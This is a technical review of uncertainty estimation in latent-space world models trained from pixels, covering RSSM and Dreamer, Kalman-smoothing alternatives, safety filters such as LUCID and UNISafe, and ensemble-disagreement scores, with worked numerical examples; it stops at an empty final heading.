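# Uncertainty estimation in latent-space world models trained from pixels

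## How a world model learns to predict from pixels

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe or experience after its actions. Robots, driving systems and game-playing agents use such models to compare the likely outcomes of several actions before taking one. When the agent's main sensor is a camera, the model usually works on a compressed description of the scene. One neural network, the encoder, turns the images so far into a vector of numbers called the latent. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The agent then uses the predicted latents to plan.

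Some of these predictions will be wrong, so uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a number that should be high when an error is likely. A planner can use this number to avoid situations the model predicts badly, an exploring agent can use it to find where new data would help, and a safety monitor can use it to stop a robot in time. Most methods compute the number in the latent space, usually from the disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models. Whether it tracks error in the physical world depends on how training shapes that space.

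### Why predict latents and not images

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a world model as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and an action. If sensors report every relevant physical quantity, the state can be those measurements. For a pole hinged on a moving cart, they are the cart's position, the pole's angle and the two velocities. A camera measures none of these directly. A single frame contains no velocities, and objects can move out of view. In one benchmark task used in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), the camera is fixed and the cart can roll out of its view. The encoder therefore has to infer the state from the history of images and actions.

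Some world models predict whole images, but this takes more computation. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers. PlaNet (Hafner et al., 2018) evaluates thousands of candidate action sequences at every step, and it can do so without generating any images because it computes the expected reward from the latent. Images can also contain details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the leaves behind a gate that a robot has to open. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) argue in *TD-MPC2* that accurately predicting raw observations over long horizons is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control.

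### One step of a recurrent state-space model

PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which the Dreamer agents later adopted. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) describes it as the dominant architecture for model-based reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) from images. The RSSM's latent state has two parts, a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$.

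Take a robot arm that pushes a cup across a table. After each push, a recurrent network computes the new memory from the old memory, the old random part and the action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

From this memory alone, before any new image, the dynamics model outputs a distribution over $z_t$. This is the prior. It might spread its probability over two outcomes, one in which the cup slid and one in which it tipped over. Then the camera image $x_t$ arrives. The encoder combines it with the memory and outputs a second distribution over $z_t$, the posterior, which will normally be narrower, since the image shows what the cup did. The model draws a sample of $z_t$ from the posterior. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, the decoder reconstructs the image and a further network predicts the reward $r_t$, the task's score for that step. The four distributions are:

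- prior: $p(z_t \mid h_t)$
- posterior: $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$
- decoder: $p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$
- reward predictor: $p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$

Hafner and colleagues found that good planning needed both parts of the latent, the memory and the random part. A model with only the memory can predict just one future for each action, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. If the latent has only the random part, information has to pass through a new random draw at every step, so the model has trouble remembering anything for long. The researchers also made all information from the image pass through the sampling step, so that the decoder could not bypass it.

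In PlaNet, the prior and posterior are Gaussians with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which uses sets of discrete categories instead and adds a predictor of whether the episode continues. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior, so no category has a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

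### The training objective

Training adjusts all the networks together to maximize a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded images and rewards, given the actions:

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big] \Big)$$

The first term favors latents from which the decoder can reconstruct the image. In PlaNet, the decoder is a Gaussian with fixed variance, so this term amounts to a penalty on squared pixel error. The second term favors latents from which the task's reward can be predicted.

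The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the image moves the latent away from the dynamics model's prediction. If the latent has one coordinate and both distributions are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. It is 0.5 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) when the means are 1 apart and 4.5 nats when they are 3 apart.

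Training can shrink this divergence by moving the prior toward the posterior, which improves prediction, or by moving the posterior toward the prior, which makes the encoder produce latents that are easier to predict, if necessary by keeping less information from the image. DreamerV3 uses a separate loss term for each, with weights of 1 and 0.1 respectively. It disables both terms when the divergence is below 1 nat, because otherwise the latent could become trivial to predict and hold too little information about the image. The divergence of 0.5 nats in the example would therefore contribute no gradient.

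The divergence term compares the prior with the posterior one step ahead. Chaining perfect one-step predictions would give perfect long ones, but Hafner and colleagues point out that when a model has limited capacity, the best one-step predictor is generally not the best over many steps. They added a loss on multi-step predictions, which helped several of their models, but the final RSSM agent does not use it.

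### How Dreamer learns from imagined rollouts

Long predictions matter because Dreamer's policy, the network that chooses actions, learns only from them. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. It starts from posterior latents that the encoder has computed from recorded experience. From each one, the policy picks an action, the memory updates, and the next $z_t$ comes from the prior, because there is no image to encode for an action that was never taken. The reward predictor estimates the reward, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence of latents is called an imagined rollout. Thousands of rollouts run in parallel, and training adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward. In DreamerV3, a rollout lasts 16 steps, and another network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow.

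The method works very well by the usual measure. DreamerV3 beat specialized algorithms on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which still trains its policy in imagination and learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

During an imagined rollout, no real images correct the model's mistakes. Berger and colleagues distinguish rollouts that use the prior alone from "posterior-informed" ones, in which each one-step prediction starts from a latent that a real image has just updated. An error in a posterior-informed rollout lasts one step before the next image corrects it, while an error in a prior-only rollout becomes part of the input to the next prediction. The policy makes this worse because it is trained to maximize predicted reward, so it favors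 regions where the model wrongly predicts high reward as much as regions where the reward really is high. Researchers want uncertainty estimates largely because of these problems.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and distribution shift

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or hidden causes, as in the roll of a die, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric often depends on the model, because a richer model that tracks additional hidden variables can resolve what a simpler model has to treat as noise (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained models on the cart and pole and then tried to recover the velocities from the latents. The error, relative to that of a control fitted to shuffled data, was 10 to 11% with three frames as input and about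 130% with one. The one-frame model therefore has to treat the pole's next position as partly random, and more single frames would not remove that uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a robot that has never touched wet glass has high epistemic uncertainty about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, organize their standard survey around this criterion of reducibility, which doesn't specify what data would reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates ignorance that shrinks with more samples of the same kind from ignorance that only a different kind of data can remove. Suppose every heavy block in a robot's training data is large and red, and every light one is small and blue. The robot could find out whether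 a small red block is heavy by lifting one, but not from a million more blocks like those in its training data.

Distribution shift means that the data in use differ from the training data, and inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. The images may change. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in driving simulators with glare, occlusion, jitter, colour distortion and delayed frames. The behaviour may also change while the camera works perfectly. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) observes that a world model trained alongside a policy is accurate only in the situations that policy covers. In both cases the encoder still outputs a latent, which may look ordinary.

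### Four families of model

Other latent models drop the image decoder and train the dynamics model to match the encoder's output for the next image. Without a decoder, the encoder can map every image to the same vector, which makes the next latent perfectly predictable but the model useless. The families of latent models differ mainly in how they prevent this.

TD-MPC2 also predicts the reward and the value, which is the expected sum of future rewards. Most of its 104 benchmark tasks use measured states, and another ten tasks use images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced LeWM, which uses no rewards. Its loss is the squared error of the predicted latent plus a penalty that pushes the distribution of the latents toward a standard Gaussian, which a constant vector cannot match. DINO-WM avoids the problem of constant latents by using a fixed encoder, DINOv2, pretrained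 on a large collection of images, and learning only the dynamics.

| Model | What the latent has to predict | What rules out a constant latent | Image decoder | How the agent chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Current image, reward, next latent | Image reconstruction | Yes, and it shapes the latent | Policy learned on imagined rollouts |
| TD-MPC2 | Next latent, reward, value | Reward and value | None | Planning, with help from a learned policy |
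| LeWM | Next latent | Gaussian penalty | None in training | Planning toward the latent of a goal image |
| DINO-WM | Next latent | Frozen encoder | Optional, for display only | Planning toward the latent of a goal image |

### Scoring errors in learned coordinates

Researchers first established ensemble methods of this sort on models of measured states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues planned with an ensemble of such models and, using an eighth of the data, matched a leading model-free algorithm on a simulated running robot. The coordinates of a measured state come from outside the model, so training cannot change the units of the model's error. If the model predicts a joint angle of 30 degrees and the sensor reads 35, the error is 5 degrees.

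A latent model's prediction error has no fixed scale, because the target is the encoder's own output for the next image, and in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM the encoder is also trained. If the encoder shrank every latent tenfold, the squared prediction error would fall a hundredfold without the model predicting the physical world any better. LeWM's Gaussian penalty fixes the scale, and a frozen encoder fixes the whole coordinate system, but neither guarantees that the latents capture what matters. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a loss of LeWM's type can reach its minimum even when the encoder discards every unstable direction of a system, meaning every direction in which small disturbances grow unless a controller corrects them.

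Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore set two conditions for a faithful latent model. Predicting the next latent must give the same result as encoding the next observation, and different physical states must get different latents. A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. They measured the first by the share of variance in the encoded latents that the predicted latents explain. On the cart-and-pole task, LeWM trained from pixels reached 96.7% at ten steps but earned a reward of 151, compared with 757 for the same method with measured states. Part of that gap may come from the horizon, since swinging the pole up takes far longer than ten steps. TD-MPC2 trained from pixels reached only 29.6% and still solved the task, so reward cannot replace a physical check either.

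*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case, a system whose latent model makes no prediction error while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. An ensemble trained on those latents could agree perfectly and predict every latent correctly, even as the physical state became unsafe.

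## What the spread of a predicted latent means

An RSSM outputs a distribution over the next latent. The width of that distribution mostly reflects how much outcomes varied in the training data after similar histories and actions. It is not a reliable measure of uncertainty caused by a lack of data, because it can be narrow in a situation for which the model has no training data.

### What training fits the width to

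The divergence term in the training objective pulls the prior toward the posteriors that the encoder produces. Suppose that $n$ training steps share the same memory and action, and that in one coordinate the posterior at step $i$ is a Gaussian with mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$. If the posteriors stay fixed, the Gaussian prior with the smallest average divergence has the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2$$

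The first term is the average variance of the posteriors and the second is the variance of their means. In the example of the robot that pushes a cup, suppose half of the pushes make the cup slide, which the encoder places at +1, and half tip it over, which it places at −1, each time with a posterior variance of 0.01. The best prior then has a variance of 1.01, whether the robot has made 100 pushes or 100,000, whereas epistemic uncertainty would shrink as the robot made more pushes. With DreamerV3's discrete categories, the best prior is the average of the posteriors, which doesn't depend on the amount of data either.

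In familiar situations the width is still useful, because outcomes that varied before will probably vary again. The width also reflects some of the model's own error. If a network is too small to distinguish two situations, it has to predict one wide distribution that covers the outcomes of both.

An unfamiliar situation contributes nothing to the loss, so the width of the prior there depends on how the network extrapolates. If the robot has pushed cups only on a dry table, where they always slid equally far, training favors a variance near 0.01. The network might output a wide prior for a wet table, but the loss does not train it to do so or penalize it for predicting 0.01 there too.

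### Why an RSSM overestimates noise

The width can be wrong even on familiar data. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RSSMs systematically overestimate aleatoric uncertainty because of how they infer latents. If we ignore the deterministic memory, which doesn't affect the argument, an RSSM's posterior over $z_t$ depends only on the previous latent, the action and the current image. Later images also carry information about $z_t$, and exact inference, known as smoothing, would use all of them. The lower bound that the RSSM maximizes in training falls short of the true log-probability by the divergence between the RSSM's posterior and the exact one. The bound therefore can't in general become exact, even for a linear system with Gaussian noise, where smoothing has an exact formula.

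The divergence term trains the dynamics model to give a reasonable probability to the step from $z_{t-1}$ to the new posterior, but $z_{t-1}$ is drawn from a belief that doesn't take $x_t$ into account. Sometimes $x_t$ reveals that $z_{t-1}$ was wrong. A smoothing model would correct $z_{t-1}$, but an RSSM can't, so its dynamics model has to treat the correction as if it were a change in the world.

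Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a person who holds a box and says there is a hamster inside. When the box opens, a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied, but the RSSM's assumptions don't allow the first belief to be revised, so the model learns that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

They then measured the effect in a simple system whose true parameters are known. The state has four dimensions and follows a slightly damped oscillation with a noise variance of 0.01 per step, and the observations are the state plus noise of variance 0.025. From 1,000 sequences of 50 steps, they learned the 16 entries of the transition matrix and a single variance for the transition noise, with everything else fixed at its true value. The learned variance matched the true 0.01 with the smoothing objective but was much larger with the RSSM objective, which also gave a transition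 matrix about ten times further from the true one. The smoothing results were the same whether inference used an exact formula or a neural network, so the difference came from the objective rather than the network.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it measures the inflation only in a toy system. RSSMs trained on images have no true latent variance to compare with, and Becker and Neumann relied on the agents' rewards.

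### Kalman smoothing with dropout

Their alternative, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), has no deterministic memory. Its encoder outputs an estimate $w$ of the latent along with a variance $\sigma_w^2$ for that estimate, which should be high when the image shows little. The model combines this with its prediction, which has mean $\mu^-$ and variance $P^-$, by the Kalman update, which is Bayes' rule for Gaussians:

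$$\mu^+ = \mu^- + K(w - \mu^-), \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + \sigma_w^2}$$

If the prediction has variance 1 and a clear image has variance 0.25, the estimate moves 80% of the way toward the image. If something blocks the view and the image's variance rises to 9, the estimate moves only 10% of the way.

During training, a backward pass then corrects the earlier estimates. In one dimension, with dynamics that multiply the latent by $A$, the smoothed estimate is

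$$\mu^s_{t-1} = \mu^+_{t-1} + C\,(\mu^s_t - \mu^-_t), \qquad C = \frac{A\,P^+_{t-1}}{P^-_t}$$

Suppose that $A$ is 1, the earlier estimate has variance 1 and the transition noise is 0.01. Then $P^-_t$ is 1.01 and $C$ is about 0.99. Smoothing attributes 99% of the discrepancy to the earlier estimate and 1% to the transition, whereas an RSSM would have to attribute all of it to the transition. The backward pass adds no learned parameters. When the agent acts, it has no future images, so it uses only the forward estimates.

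For epistemic uncertainty, the VRKN uses Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the units at certain points in the dynamics network. Each random choice gives a slightly different network, and the differences between these networks' predictions serve as a proxy for uncertainty about the weights.

### Does inflated noise replace epistemic uncertainty?

Many agents that learn a model of measured states need an explicit estimate of epistemic uncertainty, such as an ensemble, to keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors. PlaNet and Dreamer succeed without one. Becker and Neumann conjecture that the inflated noise serves the same purpose because it makes the dynamics model assign more probability to unlikely events, which prevents overconfident predictions.

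If so, removing the inflation should hurt an agent's performance, and adding epistemic uncertainty should restore it. This happened with the VRKN. Across eight standard tasks with Dreamer agents, its average final reward was 524 without dropout and 715 with it, compared with 695 for the ordinary RSSM. Adding dropout to the RSSM barely changed its reward (692). But when Becker and Neumann gave the RSSM a simple form of smoothing, its reward fell to 578, and adding dropout raised it only to 603. They attribute this to the extra network the smoother needs.

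The conjecture is plausible, but these results don't settle it. Dropout also regularizes networks in ways that have little to do with representing ignorance, and the VRKN restricts its transition noise to between 0.001 and 0.1. A more direct test would be to increase the VRKN's transition noise by hand, leave dropout off and check whether the rewards recover. Even if the conjecture is right, the inflation can replace only the regularizing effect of epistemic uncertainty. The inflation comes from corrections to earlier beliefs in the training data, so there is no reason for it to grow where data are missing.

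### Tests with hidden and missing images

The standard tasks are nearly deterministic, so Becker and Neumann built versions of four of them in which noise and hidden information matter. In some, discs float across the image or walls slide over it. In others, the model receives an image only every four to eight steps. A sensor-fusion version adds measurements of part of the system, such as the cup's position but not the ball's, at every step. Most versions also add random noise to the actions. Averaged over the four tasks, the final rewards of the Dreamer agents, out of a possible 1,000, were:

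| Condition | RSSM | VRKN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 885 | 887 |
| Floating discs, noisy actions | 510 | 557 |
| Sliding walls, noisy actions | 685 | 752 |
| Missing images | 397 | 543 |
| Missing images, noisy actions | 295 | 497 |
| Sensor fusion | 637 | 738 |
| Sensor fusion, noisy actions | 487 | 653 |

The gap is largest when images are missing and the actions are noisy, as expected from the argument. The estimate drifts for several steps without an image. When one arrives, the RSSM has to account for the whole discrepancy in the last transition, while smoothing spreads it over all the steps since the previous image. The VRKN can also skip its update when there is no image, but this doesn't explain its advantage, because a version that received a flag for missing images instead, as the RSSM did, performed just as well.

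Rewards measure uncertainty only indirectly, and the two models differ in more than their inference. The reconstructed images give some further support. In one sequence where neither the cup nor the ball was visible, the VRKN's reconstruction hardly changed, while the RSSM's showed movements with no visual evidence behind them.

Later work has built on the design but hasn't tested the conjecture in isolation. Becker, Freymuth and Neumann (2024), in *KalMamba*, keep both smoothing and dropout, and call explicit epistemic uncertainty crucial when a model uses smoothing. Their main change is to compute the dynamics parameters with a sequence model called Mamba, which speeds up the method by letting the Kalman steps run in parallel over time. KalMamba is competitive with the RSSM and the VRKN. Luis (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under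 Partial Observability*, puts Kalman filter layers into agents that have no world model, and finds that the layers do best where decisions depend on reasoning about uncertainty. That supports tracking uncertainty about the current state explicitly, but it doesn't show whether inflated noise replaces epistemic uncertainty. DreamerV3 still infers its latents from the memory and the current image alone, so the original criticism should apply to it too, although Becker and Neumann tested only Gaussian latents.

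### Planning against the spread

If the spread reflects how outcomes varied, a planner can use it as evidence of hidden causes. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, consider a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion can serve the egg properly or flip it, depending on friction that the camera can't show. An RSSM trained on both outcomes will assign probability to both. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, trains a safety policy against an adversary that picks the worst plausible outcome at each step.

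The adversary replaces the predicted distribution $f$ with another distribution $f^d$, subject to a limit on the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f^d(\cdot \mid z,a)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid z,a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, this lets the adversary shift the mean by up to $\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it can shift a prediction with $\sigma = 1$ by 1, and a prediction with $\sigma = 0.1$ by 0.1. The protection is therefore proportional to the model's spread, and if the prior is wrongly narrow, the adversary can barely shift the mean.

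Seo and Bajcsy first tested this on a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses. A safety filter that used the average prediction failed in 11.4% of trials, one that used the worst of ten samples failed in 6.1%, and LUCID failed in 3.8%. The filter classified 79% of the safe states as unsafe when it measured plausibility by ordinary distance in the latent space instead of by divergence. On a real robot serving the egg, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

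LUCID also helped in a simulated block-pouring task with fixed, deterministic physics. Failures fell from 56% without a filter to 39% with the ordinary filter and 18% with LUCID. The spread there came from details too small to see in the images and from the model's imperfect fit. So LUCID can guard against anything that made outcomes vary in the training data, including some of the model's own errors on familiar inputs.

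Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that a safety filter based on the spread of predicted latents can't guard against an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. The spread alone also can't show whether a predicted latent is realistic, because a learned dynamics model may give high probability to latents that correspond to no real situation. LUCID therefore needs a separate out-of-distribution detector, and without it the car's filter classified 38% of safe states as unsafe. Seo and Bajcsy's proof that the filter does not overestimate safety also assumes that the learned representation adds no error, so the proof doesn't cover cases where the model encodes an image incorrectly.

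### Sampling several futures

Models such as LeWM predict a single latent and have no spread to use. If a fridge could be on the robot's left or its right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two latents, which may match neither. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, replace this prediction with flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into samples from a distribution. Training draws a noise vector $z^{(0)}$, takes the encoded future $z^{(1)}$ and mixes them:

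$$z^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,z^{(0)} + \tau\,z^{(1)}$$

The network takes the mixture, the history and the actions as input and learns to predict the direction $z^{(1)} - z^{(0)}$. To plan, the agent draws several noise vectors and follows the learned directions from each to get several possible futures. These futures can form separate clusters, one with the fridge on the left and one with it on the right, which a single Gaussian can't represent.

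The spread $\mathcal{U}$ is the variance of the samples, averaged over the latent's coordinates. While LUCID protects the robot against varied outcomes, EpicWorldModel favors them by minimizing the distance to the goal minus an exploration bonus $\beta\,\mathcal{U}$, with weight $\beta$. In a simulated kitchen where less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the agent reached the fridge in five of six episodes with the bonus and in one of six without it. When the fridge was almost fully visible, the bonus slightly reduced success, from 21 to 19 of 22 episodes. The numbers are small, but one would expect this pattern if the spread reflects hidden parts of the scene.

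Feng and colleagues call the samples an ensemble and their variance disagreement, but all the samples come from one network. Separately trained networks can differ because the data left their predictions undetermined, but samples from a single network can't differ for that reason. The proof that $\mathcal{U}$ estimates the true variance of the future assumes a "well-trained" predictor, whose samples follow the true distribution. That assumption may fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the network could place every sample on the wrong side of the room.

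They also justify the bonus as a proxy for information gain by treating the noise vector as the unknown to be learned. But the noise vector is a random input to the network, not a fact about the kitchen. An agent that looks behind a cabinet learns where the fridge is, but it learns nothing about the next frame by watching a screen of random static. If the latent encodes the static, $\mathcal{U}$ is high in both cases, and the planner cannot distinguish them.

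## Ensemble disagreement in latent space

Latent disagreement measures how much predictions differ between several networks, rather than between samples from one network. The networks, called the members of an ensemble, each predict the next latent from the same current latent and action. Computing their disagreement doesn't require the next image, so an agent can do it for actions it has only imagined.

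The ensemble members start from different random weights and usually see the training data in different orders. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful. Where data are missing, the starting weights still affect what each network predicts, so the predictions tend to differ. They aren't guaranteed to differ, because the training loss doesn't reward disagreement there.

### A worked example

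Suppose that five members predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 for one coordinate of the next latent. The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of these predictions around their mean $\bar\mu$:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 = \frac{0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.004$$

If another encoder represents the same scenes with every latent ten times as large, the members predict 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10, and the variance is 0.4. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would reject this prediction but accept the equivalent one from the first model.

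The formula doesn't include the true value, so the variance is 0.004 whether the true value is 1.0, which matches the members' average prediction, or 2.0, in which case every member is wrong.

### Small predictors beside the world model

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that explores without rewards so that its world model can later be used for many tasks. Alongside an ordinary RSSM, it trains five small networks with two hidden layers each. Each network takes the RSSM's state and an action and predicts the features the encoder will extract from the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Sekar and colleagues also tried predicting the RSSM's memory, its random part or both, but the image features worked best, possibly because predicting such a large vector requires larger networks.

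The exploring policy's reward is the variance of the five predictions, multiplied by 10,000. (Sekar and colleagues divide by $K-1$ when computing the variance, which would give 0.005 in the example.) The policy learns from imagined rollouts, so it can head for situations many steps away where the predictors would disagree. Once the agent has visited those situations, training on the new data brings the predictions closer together and the reward falls.

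The justification comes from information theory. An agent that doesn't know the best weights $w$ for its predictor should choose actions whose outcomes would tell it most about them. If $e_{t+1}$ stands for the features of the next image, the expected information gain is

$$I(e_{t+1}; w \mid h_t, z_t, a_t) = H(e_{t+1} \mid h_t, z_t, a_t) - H(e_{t+1} \mid w, h_t, z_t, a_t)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is what would remain for an agent that knew the weights. Plan2Explore treats each member as a Gaussian with a fixed variance, so the second term is constant and only the first matters. That term has no convenient formula for a mixture of Gaussians. Sekar and colleagues replace it with the variance of the means, which also grows as the members move apart.

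### Transition models that share an encoder

An exploring agent can correct a bad estimate by collecting more data. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings, so if its policy exploits an error in the model, the error goes undetected until the policy is deployed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses disagreement as a penalty. Its method, LOMPO, replaces the RSSM's single prior network with an ensemble of $K$ prior networks that share one encoder, one recurrent memory and one decoder. Each training step uses one randomly chosen member, so training takes about as much compute as for a single model.

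During an imagined rollout, a random member supplies the next latent $z_t$, and the policy receives the average predicted reward minus a penalty $\lambda u$, with

$$u = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log p_k(z_t \mid h_t, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big]$$

The penalty is high when some members assign the sampled latent a high likelihood and others a low one. A theorem shows that the return in the penalized model is a lower bound on the real return if the penalty is at least as large as a suitably scaled bound on the model's true error. But Rafailov and colleagues cannot compute such a bound, so they use disagreement as a heuristic. The theorem also assumes that the latent contains everything needed to predict what happens next.

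*Learning to Plan Optimistically* (Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) presented LOVE, which also shares the encoder and decoder but gives each of five members its own transition, reward and value networks. It compares the members' predicted returns (long-run rewards) instead of their latents. The exploring policy maximizes $\mu_G + \beta\sigma_G$, where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five returns, so it tries actions that might turn out very well. Returns are in units of reward, so stretching the latent doesn't change this score.

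Ensembles nearly always share the encoder because latents from different encoders aren't comparable. If two world models train separately on the same videos, one might represent a cup at the edge of the table by +3 in its first coordinate, and the other by −5 in its seventh. Both could predict the cup's motion perfectly, but their latents would still differ greatly. A shared encoder gives all the members the same target. It also saves computation, since processing images takes a lot of it.

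The drawback is that all the members receive the same encoding, so they can't disagree about what is in the image. If the encoder represents a wet table as a dry one, all five predict how a cup will move on a dry table. Models with separate encoders could disagree about this, but one would have to compare their predictions on some quantity outside the latent space, such as the reward or the cup's position in centimetres.

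### An ensemble fitted to a finished model

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train the RSSM, freeze it, and then fit a separate ensemble of five or ten predictors to the latents that its encoder produces from the recorded data. Each predictor outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate. They use the ensemble in a safety filter called UNISafe.

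Seo and colleagues argue against putting the ensemble inside the RSSM because the encoder changes throughout training, which would keep changing the targets the members learn. When they tried training one random member at a time, as LOMPO does, the representation was weaker and the uncertainty less reliable. A separate ensemble of small networks also remains computationally practical when the world model is very large. But they acknowledge that it measures its own uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model the robot plans with.

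What an ensemble is trained to predict also affects what its disagreement can reveal. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) trains ten predictors to match the latents predicted by a frozen dynamics model, rather than those the encoder produces from the next image. If the frozen model wrongly predicts that every cup slides, ten good imitators will agree that it slides. Their disagreement can indicate that a latent and action are unusual, but it can't reveal an error they have all copied. The paper therefore treats high disagreement only as a heuristic sign of sparse data.

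### Separating noise from ignorance

Sekar and colleagues treat the variance of the means as purely epistemic, while Seo and colleagues object that this variance mixes ignorance with noise. Both are partly right, because the effect of noise depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, every member converges to the average outcome, so even random static would eventually produce no disagreement. With limited data, noise still matters. If each member had its own sample of $n$ outcomes with variance $\sigma^2$, the members' averages would differ with a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. After 100 pushes of a cup, that is 0.01 if the outcomes have variance 1 and 0.0001 if they have variance 0.01. This variance reflects real ignorance about the average outcome, but the agent would need many more pushes to reduce it to the same level in the noisy case, and the score doesn't account for that.

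UNISafe uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence instead. It subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their mixture:

$$u = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_2(p_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

The second term removes the noise that the members themselves predict. For Gaussians, the result has an exact formula. In one dimension, if all members predict the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

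$$u = -\log\bigg[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\exp\Big(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{4\sigma^2}\Big)\bigg]$$

The table below gives the scores for the five predictions in the example. LOMPO's penalty depends on which latent the model samples, and the table uses a sample one standard deviation above the mean.

| Score | Predicted noise $\sigma = 0.1$ | Predicted noise $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.1$, then everything stretched tenfold |
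|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of means | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| LOMPO's penalty | 0.46 | 0.004 | 0.46 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

LOMPO's penalty and the Jensen–Rényi divergence both measure the differences between ensemble members relative to the noise, so neither depends on the scale of the latent. The Jensen–Rényi divergence separates noise from epistemic uncertainty more cleanly. LOMPO's penalty also varies with the randomly sampled latent. For the same five predictions and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 0.06 if the sample falls exactly on the mean and 0.46 if it falls one standard deviation above.

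However, the Jensen–Rényi divergence of an ensemble with $K$ members can't exceed $\log K$, which is 1.61 for five members. In a latent with 512 coordinates, it already reaches 1.59 when every pair of members differs by 0.2 standard deviations in each coordinate, so it may barely distinguish moderate from extreme disagreement.

Both scores also need the members to estimate the noise correctly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) reports a severe failure of this kind in RWM-U, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. Each member of its ensemble predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, but the training loss is the squared error of a random sample from that distribution. The expected loss is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer, which is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero. In the released model, the predicted $\sigma$ was 1,827 times smaller than the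 actual one-step error. RWM-U doesn't use $\sigma$ in its penalty, but with noise estimates like these, the Jensen–Rényi divergence would indicate near-total disagreement even when the members' predictions barely differed.

### Gains in exploration and offline learning

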